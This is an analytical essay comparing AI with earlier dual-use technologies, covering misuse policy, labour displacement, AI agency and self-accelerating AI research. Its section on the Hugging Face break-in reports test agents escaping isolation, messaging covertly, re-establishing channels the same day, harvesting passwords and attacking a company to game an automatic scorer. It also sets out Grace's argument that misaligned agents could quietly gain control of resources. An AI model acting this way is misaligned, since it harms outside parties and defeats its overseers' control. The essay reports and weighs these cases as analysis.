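Neither example quite shows that supervisors will disappear. Someone still has to choose which proteins to study, and patients will want someone to be accountable for the resulting drug. But one person can supervise many machines, so humans could keep control even if supervisory jobs did not replace most of the jobs that AI displaced.

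### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation policies, which they take to include export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm, whoever causes it.

They illustrate the difference with phishing, in which a fraudster sends a convincing message to steal a password. A model that writes persuasive emails cannot detect whether a customer wants one for marketing or fraud. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff stop phishing better than any restriction on writing emails would. Likewise, software developers can use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do.

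Their objections to nonproliferation are partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and as training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more computers. They also think nonproliferation would create new dangers. If most products relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a closely guarded model leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

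For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, much as governments already do. This keeps the third assumption of the dual-use model but moves the chokepoint from the AI system to the laboratory. The restrictions would fail if someone discovered one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, which by definition need nothing scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

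They have since objected to some of the support for their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because their argument had never depended on how good the latest model was.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) makes a more important clarification. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not of safety. They explain that these were always separate arguments. Slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual effects on employment, but it doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have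 for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were free to everyone and became a mainstay of defence.

They nonetheless expect a rough transition and say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Restricting access might help, but only for a few months or so, because freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly accepts that misuse could kill thousands or even millions of people, but thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

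This position has a gap that follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory. A hospital has to choose, buy, test and learn to use new defences, and they have explained at length why hospitals do this slowly. An attacker can skip all of these steps. A few extra months could therefore help defenders a good deal, so the case for delaying access to the most dangerous capabilities is stronger than their general hostility to nonproliferation suggests. They partly agree, since they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

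### Whether AI has to wait for institutions

The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. It disagrees most about AI's future, expecting it to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. It also disputes several of the arguments directly.

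The AI Futures Project argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The project thinks the most important adopters will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. The AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.

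One objection is that the supposed speed limit on learning applies only to present AI. Self-driving cars took two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so two decades can't be the minimum. The cars took that long because AI needs far more examples than people do, and that may improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* relays a related suggestion that an AI that became superb at programming might gain general skills it could apply to other work without much further feedback.

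The point about doctors is weaker than it sounds, because a survey of who uses ChatGPT doesn't show that anyone has reorganised a hospital around it. The AI Futures Project makes a better argument when it explains that doctors could start so easily because AI fits into existing work much as a paralegal fits into a law firm. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rebuild plants designed for steam, whereas offices are already designed for workers who read, write and talk. If AI can take a place in them as such a worker, the 40-year delay after Edison is a poor guide to how long AI will take, even allowing for the months that new employees need to learn how a firm works.

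*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. A change can take half a century and still be unlike any before it. This seems correct, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about speed without settling whether AI differs in kind.

### What steam had already done

The history of ordinary, lawful use gives Narayanan and Kapoor a stronger case. According to a *Prospect* article (2025) on their work, neither electricity nor the internet required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics. But industrialisation as a whole did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list its harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and the rise of socialism and Marxism in response.

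Most of that harm came from machines that worked as intended. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in describing two effects of new technology. Machines take over people's tasks (the displacement effect), and technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Displacement was widespread in early industrial Britain. In Manchester, hand-loom weavers survived on collapsing wages by working up to 18 hours a day. Output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and pay began to keep up with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century.

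According to Knowable Magazine, the economist David Ricardo at first believed that the new spinning machines would benefit everyone. But by 1821 he had concluded that machinery could injure workers.

So the dual-use model's assumption about wide peaceful use was already false of steam power. If AI caused mass unemployment, that would show that AI is like the power loom in this respect, not that it is unprecedented.

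The precedent is not very comforting. Parliament rejected the weavers' appeals for a minimum wage, and factory inspectors, legal trade unions and unemployment insurance arrived over roughly a century, too late for most of the weavers. Workers eventually benefited from reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for labour, which the IMF says grew stronger in the later nineteenth century. New industries needed engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators.

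People who think AI is different can reply that reinstatement requires work that people still do better than machines. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* overstates the case by claiming that every earlier technology complemented human thought. Automatic exchanges replaced most telephone operators, and spreadsheets later replaced clerks' arithmetic. But the operators and clerks could look for other work that needed a human mind. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate increasingly large portions of human occupations, and says this is hard to call normal. If AI can also learn most of the new tasks it creates, displaced workers will have far fewer jobs to move into than the weavers' children had.

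## The view that AI is a new supply of labour and of agents

The weavers' children found work because the new industries still needed people who could think. In *AI* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that this dependence on human thinking is ending. She thinks AI, unlike earlier technologies, is making cognitive labour into an industrial product and adding new agents to the world. Cognitive labour here means any thinking that gets something done, from walking round a coffee table to planning a corporate takeover, so it includes much more than intellectual labour.

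### Thinking as an industrial product

Until recently, nearly all useful thinking took place in human heads, so it was expensive and slow to increase. Grace compares the present change to the shift from gathering wild plants to growing crops. People had increased the supply of thinking before, by having more children and by inventing concepts and tools that made each brain more effective. But a larger population also needs more thinking, and tools need people with time to use them. AI that does the thinking itself largely avoids both limits.

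Grace grants that the difference may be one of quantity, with nothing new in concept. A change in quantity can still invalidate the dual-use model's assumptions that skill is scarce and that experts must cooperate. If someone could rent as much expert work as the Soviet biological weapons programme got from its staff, skill would no longer be scarce and no expert would have to agree to help. This would be true even if every machine did exactly what its user asked.

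Grace also asks who will control the new supply. Everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking, and most people have to sell a good part of it to live. The head of a large company might indirectly control a million times as much. But employees keep some thinking for themselves and use it to learn about the world, bargain, and work out their political interests. AI labour doesn't come with a share for each person. She expects ordinary people to find it harder to see through political spin when those who produce it can buy far more thinking than any citizen has.

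She says that a vast new supply of cognitive labour "seems actively great" on its own. An unequal distribution of it seems bad to her, but not fatal.

### A substitute for labour in general

Amodei makes the economic part of this case in more detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", as opposed to a substitute for particular jobs, and he uses farming to explain what he means. Better ploughs and then threshing machines took over parts of a farmer's work. Farmers did the rest and produced more. If machines do 90 per cent of a job, a worker who spends all day on the remaining 10 per cent can turn out ten times as much:

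Output per worker, compared with no machines = 1 ÷ share of the job that people still do

If a machine does 99 per cent of a job, a worker who spends all their time on the remaining 1 per cent can produce 100 times as much. The machine is then still a strong complement to the worker, provided that buyers want the extra output. At 100 per cent this no longer holds, because no worker is left whose output could grow. Tractors and combine harvesters brought farming close to that point. Some 250 years ago 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms, and the share is now in the low single digits. The descendants of those farming families went to work in factories and later in offices.

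Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI taking the same course, partly because it is advancing so fast. Within about two years, he writes, models went from barely finishing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some programmers, including some at Anthropic. He concedes that speed by itself only makes the transition more painful, since labour markets might still recover afterwards.

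Amodei's point about breadth best answers the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Each earlier machine replaced only a fairly narrow set of human abilities, so a farmhand could learn to run a factory machine. Amodei contrasts this with entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law, which call for much the same general abilities. Graduates could choose another of these fields if AI disrupted only one, but they have fewer options if it disrupts all three and many similar jobs. AI would also be good at the new jobs that usually appear when old ones vanish.

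Amodei adds that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability within each field. In programming it has gone from mediocre to strong to very strong. Most earlier machines displaced people with a particular skill, who could learn another. AI might instead displace people of lower intellectual ability in every field at once, and they can't escape that by retraining. He notes that some economists think computers already favoured more skilled workers, though less sharply than he expects AI to.

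The formula suggests the objection that even a small leftover share of a job can keep many people busy. Amodei replies that AI developers target this leftover work by measuring what each model does badly, collecting examples of those tasks and training the next model on them. Early image generators often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a weakness that did not last, though many people thought it was permanent.

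Amodei treats speed and the ladder of ability as differences of degree. Breadth could be a difference in kind, because neither uranium nor the steam engine can learn new work. The harm that steam power did to workers faded as new jobs appeared. A machine that could learn those jobs too would remove that remedy, perhaps with lasting effects on wages.

However, the claim that AI is "general" is still a forecast. Amodei expects AI to match a very wide range of human cognitive abilities, "perhaps all of them". Any exceptions would matter, because if AI couldn't do some kinds of work, and people spent more on them as they grew richer, displaced workers could find jobs there. He doubts that physical work will be safe for long, because AI can help to design robots and then control them. He is less certain about work that customers want a human to do. He also has a commercial interest in AI, though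 it isn't obvious that he gains by warning of an unemployed underclass.

### Labour that comes with goals

The argument so far does not require AI to want anything or to act without instructions. Grace points out that various tools already think, in effect, without having an agenda. A program could draft a contract when a lawyer asks for one and then stop. A million copies of it might put most junior lawyers out of work without ever choosing what to do next. Agency can also exist with very little labour. A dog has aims and acts on them, but Grace observes that it can do too little thinking to change humanity's situation much.

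Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, without a person directing each step. Companies are keen to build agents because they are worth more than tools that somebody has to operate. Grace uses the word in a stronger sense, for a being that acts in the world to advance its own goals and interests. She calls such a being a "guy". Software that books flights meets the engineers' definition but probably not Grace's.

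She worries about how many new AI agents there could be. Until now, the only way to make new agents of any strategic importance was to have children, so the world's total could not change very fast. Migration could change a single country's total quickly, and large influxes of people have often caused great concern. Developers can start new AI agents whenever they have the chips. She also worries about what these agents will be like. New human beings have a lot in common with the people already here, but nobody knows very well how an advanced AI's mind works or what it would do if people could no longer stop it.

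At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly compared AIs to millions of immigrants who travel at the speed of light and may owe their loyalty to a foreign company or government, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He recalled that Vortigern, a fifth-century British king, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots, and that the mercenaries liked the country and took it over.

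The story fits AI only in part. The Saxon mercenaries had families and ambitions before anyone hired them, while an AI system gets its dispositions from the people who train it. In principle, that should make AI easier to manage than the mercenaries were. Grace worries that developers do not know exactly which dispositions they have produced.

Her claim about cheap labour challenges the dual-use model's assumptions about peaceful use, scarce skill and expert cooperation, while her claim about agents challenges its assumption that a human user decides what the technology does. Either claim may be right even if the other is wrong.

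### Bombs, viruses and choices

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari told the magazine *Noema* that every earlier technology was a tool, whereas AI can act as an agent. People decide what a printing press prints, and an atom bomb cannot choose its target or design a better bomb. He argued that AI can begin to make such decisions itself, and eventually decide "which new AIs to develop". In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, Edwards's (2024) interview with him for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Harari called AI the first technology able to make decisions and create new ideas by itself. He worried that it might invent financial devices that no human could understand, let alone regulate.

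Harari thinks this also makes the dangers harder to picture. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everybody could imagine, while millions of non-human agents could pose hundreds of different threats.

The case closest to a machine choosing which buildings to bomb is less clear than his contrast suggests. Harari told *Noema* that AI had been central to how Israel's armed forces found targets in Gaza, though people did the shooting. Some of those he spoke to said officers largely did what the software suggested, while others said analysts checked its suggestions thoroughly. He was not sure whom to believe, and thought practice had probably varied during the war. On the first account, the software in effect decides, though a person formally does. On the second, AI is an unusually good tool for finding possible targets, and people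 still decide which to attack.

Bombs are also a convenient comparison for Harari, because a bomb does nothing until someone sets it off and is then finished, whereas a virus goes on acting for months without anyone's decision. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about this in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *A Bomb Is Blown Up Only Once*, Joy groups engineered organisms with robots and microscopic machines because all of them can copy themselves. He explained in an interview with Walker that the harm can then spread far beyond the original act, as when a flu outbreak becomes a pandemic, and that the act may have been well meant.

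A virus can already spread without a user's decision, but it can't plan another route when it meets a closed border. AI agents are new because, given a goal, they can notice an obstacle, consider several ways round it and try the most promising one within hours.

Some earlier technologies also pursue goals. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course towards an aircraft, but it can only adjust its steering. It can't choose other means, such as stealing a password or getting help from another missile. Fissile material, pathogens and steam engines also lack an open-ended choice of means towards a goal. If Harari means that AI can have such a choice, the comparison with viruses doesn't refute him, but it does refute his broader claim that all earlier technologies were tools in people's hands.

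### Who chose the goal

Some critics think that calling AI an agent makes people seem less responsible than they are. Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a newsletter article, argues that a model pursues an objective that people choose, and that calling AI an agent "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide". If the danger comes from an alien mind, people will want guardians to contain it, but if it comes from companies' incentives, people can change those incentives.

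Harari and the newsletter that criticises him both use social media as an example. Harari says that nobody told the algorithms of Facebook and YouTube to spread hatred, but that their makers asked for more engagement and the algorithms found that outrage produced it. The newsletter argues that engineers selected those algorithms, over many rounds, to keep users on the sites because the companies sell users' time.

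These accounts are compatible. Executives chose the objective, the software found a means that they may not have foreseen, and they were responsible for continuing to use it once they saw what it did. Calling something an agent does not usually excuse whoever is in charge of it. Courts often hold an employer liable for harm that an employee does at work, even though the employee made the decision. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites a postman is not excused because the dog acted on its own initiative.

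Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's 2024 book, says that humanity has often set powerful forces in motion with unintended results. This is true, and it is why the dual-use model allows for accidents. But this history does not settle whether an accident in which the machine plans its own next move is like the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.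 OpenAI concludes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents do not seem to have been hostile. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks that were often impossible. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The people at OpenAI do not seem to have meant any harm either, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said as much, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An inspector looking for a harmful human purpose, which is the test under the Biological Weapons Convention, would have found none.

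An obvious reply is that people set up the tests badly, and OpenAI's own findings support it. The company ran the agents with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several other warnings.

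People had also shaped the agents' habits. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and that this may have made the main model more likely to cheat again. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model's aims were not those its developers intended) as of security. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour stems from particular training runs.

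All this makes OpenAI responsible for what happened, but it doesn't support the assumption that a human user decides what the technology does. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the system the agents had been using to communicate, and the agents found another way to communicate the same day.

The choice of means matters more here than it did with autonomous weapons. Someone who sends a drone against an enemy has already decided to do harm, and at least roughly to whom, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Some agents not only chose the means but also pursued immediate goals that no person had set. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some stopped working on their assigned tasks and instead collected passwords and access for the group.

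The assumption was therefore false for these agents, but it is less clear how many others it is false for. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and only a small minority of the agents it had launched took part. A chatbot that answers a question and then stops still leaves the decision to its user.

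Stricter isolation would certainly have helped to contain the agents, and OpenAI is tightening it. Someone could also argue that this is only a difference of degree, because strict enough isolation would have stopped the agents, as sealed laboratories stop germs. But people who design isolation for agents have to consider that the agents may look for ways around it, which germs can't do. OpenAI is also spending more on monitoring what its agents plan to do. This kind of control is familiar to managers of human staff, but it has no counterpart in the handling of uranium or viruses.

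### When capable agents want something else

Grace thinks that none of the changes she describes would probably be enough to threaten human extinction. She fears the combination, in which most of the new thinking ends up under the control of new agents whose values do not favour human beings. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Grace sets out the argument in three steps:

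1. People will make AI that does everything better than they do.
2. They will make it into agents that act independently and do what they want.
3. They will fail to make those agents want the right things.

Grace expects that such agents could gain control of resources without attacking anyone, in the ways people always have, by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances and persuading others. People who lost their jobs to AI would probably lose political influence to it too. She therefore treats unemployment and extinction as largely the same problem, though she allows that either could happen without the other. If AI cared about people in the right way, it could take all the jobs and still leave people in a good position.

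The third step is the hardest to establish. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that people had given them, which is very different from having a lasting ambition of their own. Their behaviour is good evidence that an agent can pursue an ordinary goal by means its makers would have forbidden, but much weaker evidence that agents will want to hold on to wealth or influence.

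Even if developers manage to make agents obedient, the worry about control of cognitive labour remains. Whoever gives the agents their orders would control that labour, and this might be a handful of companies or a single government.

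## How far AI now replaces intellectual labour

The view that AI is a new supply of labour depends on AI replacing people generally, not just in parts of their jobs. AI is improving quickly at timed tasks and small commissions, but its effects on firms' output and on employment have so far been smaller and much harder to trace.

### Tasks timed against people

The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", which expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

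1. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

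The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the chance reaches 80 per cent only when t is a quarter of h.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the work takes human professionals, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for two hours, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and its professionals start each task without background knowledge, as a new recruit would.

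*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails to find its horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. When a model solves nearly everything, the result depends on a handful of very long tasks. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

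METR's trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR timed unusually fast or slow people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

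Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. He is right that few employers would keep an accountant who got the books wrong half the time. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 per cent success, which is much shorter but growing at a similar rate. It says it would need many more tasks to measure a horizon for 99 per cent.

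*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which now include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that judgement lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

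*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers far more of the economy, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared AI's results with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. By late 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. This is good evidence that AI can do many kinds of intellectual work, although it comes from a company that sells such models. But someone had already decided what needed doing, written the instructions and gathered the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

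### Whole projects

Freelance commissions come closer to complete jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including work in architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's version, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

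At launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported. Its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 41.3 per cent as of 10 November, according to the Dutch article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

After that rise over 13 months, the launch result is outdated as evidence that AI can't do real work. Part of the rise may come from how the testers set up the agents. In July they added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, against $50 for other models, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). Half of the projects had cost the client $200 or less, so an agent that used its whole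 budget would not always have been much cheaper than the freelancer. The latest result also depends on a single model, since the runner-up scored 21.3 per cent.

Agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and organising data. They often fail when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house. They also often fail at programming projects, despite the high scores on METR's software tasks. Xinzhiyuan adds that the time a person needs for one of these projects is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, which suggests that METR's time-based measure does not apply well to other kinds of work.

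The index leaves out conversations with clients, physical work and projects that last for months, so the 41 per cent figure applies only to these projects, not to remote work as a whole. Still, when AI finishes a commission to a professional standard, it replaces a freelancer, because the client no longer needs one for that commission.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research institute, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, earned 65 per cent of the available marks. In an earlier trial, a colleague had found that AI failed all of his tasks. The newer score does not mean that Epoch could use 65 per cent of the work without changes.

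### What firms produce

Software firms adopted AI early and keep detailed records, so they are a good place to look for increased output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a twofold improvement. As the title indicates, the bottleneck is human review. Programmers normally read one another's code before it goes into a product, so when machines write more of it, more code waits to be read.

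According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A 30 per cent increase in releases is substantial by the standards of most new technologies. But downloads did not rise, which suggests that much of the new software gained few new users. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because some of the software may be valuable to the people who made it or become popular later.

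### Who still has a job

In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it can do much of the work, was 19 per cent lower than among their peers. They did not find job losses across the whole workforce.

This fits the idea that AI first replaces juniors, whose tasks are more routine and easier to describe, but does not prove it. Software companies, which employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. A gap between young workers in different occupations can reflect the business cycle as well as AI. If firms stop recruiting juniors but keep everyone else, total employment may hardly change for years.

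The freelance market should react faster, because a client who no longer needs someone doesn't post the job. In early 2026 Upwork told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Most Remote Labor Index projects are in that price range. Huxiu also cites outside counts in which entry-level postings fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, while postings on the platform as a whole fell by 19.1 per cent. Whatever the cause, demand fell across most of the platform, and it fell further for beginners.

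OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, emphasises that clients want new combinations of skills and offer larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe this. The finding is still compatible with the fall in beginners' work, because an experienced marketer who uses AI well may win commissions that used to go to several beginners.

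None of this shows that AI is replacing intellectual workers in general. If it were already replacing them faster than they could find other work, we would expect job losses among older employees and a fall in total employment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found neither.

### AI that does AI research

If AI could work out how to make better AI, it would be a supply of labour that improves itself. This is perhaps where it would differ most from earlier dangerous technologies. Breeder reactors produce more fuel than they consume, but they can't design better reactors. A virus can become more infectious through mutation and natural selection, but this involves no plan.

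OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks given to them by the company's staff. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are the company's own estimates, and employees may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved.

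In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 per cent success. Estimates based on METR's tests are more than thirty times longer.

His figure for OpenAI is less surprising than it sounds. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as three and six hours long, its October success rates give a 50 per cent horizon of nearly two and a half hours under METR's formula, but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 17 minutes. The gap is wide because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so many short tasks fail too. This calculation is rough, since it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than three hours, but it suggests that agents fail for reasons largely unrelated to length, such as missing information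 or an ambiguous request.

Anthropic reported faster change in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so the trend deserves more attention than the exact share.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic from inside and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher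 spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals by saying that the details would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

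AI agents can work fast without doing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models exist, but these researchers knew the questions better than an outside reviewer would.

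At OpenAI, too, staff told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). One researcher, though, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

### Lathes that make lathes

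Engineers also use machine tools to make machine tools. In the nineteenth century they used lathes to cut more accurate screws, and built those screws into more accurate lathes. Industry benefited greatly, but the process never accelerated out of control, because however good the lathes became, people still had to think of each improvement, try it and decide whether it worked.

AI research would differ from toolmaking if AI also did the part that people still do, and if each improvement made the next one enough easier to sustain further improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a larger role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

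Better AI yields more research, and more research yields better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express the strength of this loop as the product of the elasticities of its steps. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 per cent.

If that product is one half, a 10 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains keep shrinking, and their total approaches 20 per cent, twice the original improvement. If the product is greater than one, each gain produces a larger one and progress keeps accelerating, at least until something else runs short.

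Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that AI might improve on the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at other valuable work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But a fairly strong feedback loop that eventually fades could also produce a doubling of speed. To distinguish such a loop from full self-improvement, researchers would have to check whether the speed-up keeps growing when the supply of chips and staff does not.

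AI is currently more than a tool like a lathe, because it can plan and carry out research that someone has specified. It hasn't clearly taken over deciding which research to do or judging whether the results are good.

### Why scores run ahead of output

Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to METR's informal polls and interviews. Yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. People may well exaggerate their own productivity, but both figures could be roughly right. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for such cases:

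Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work left as it was + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

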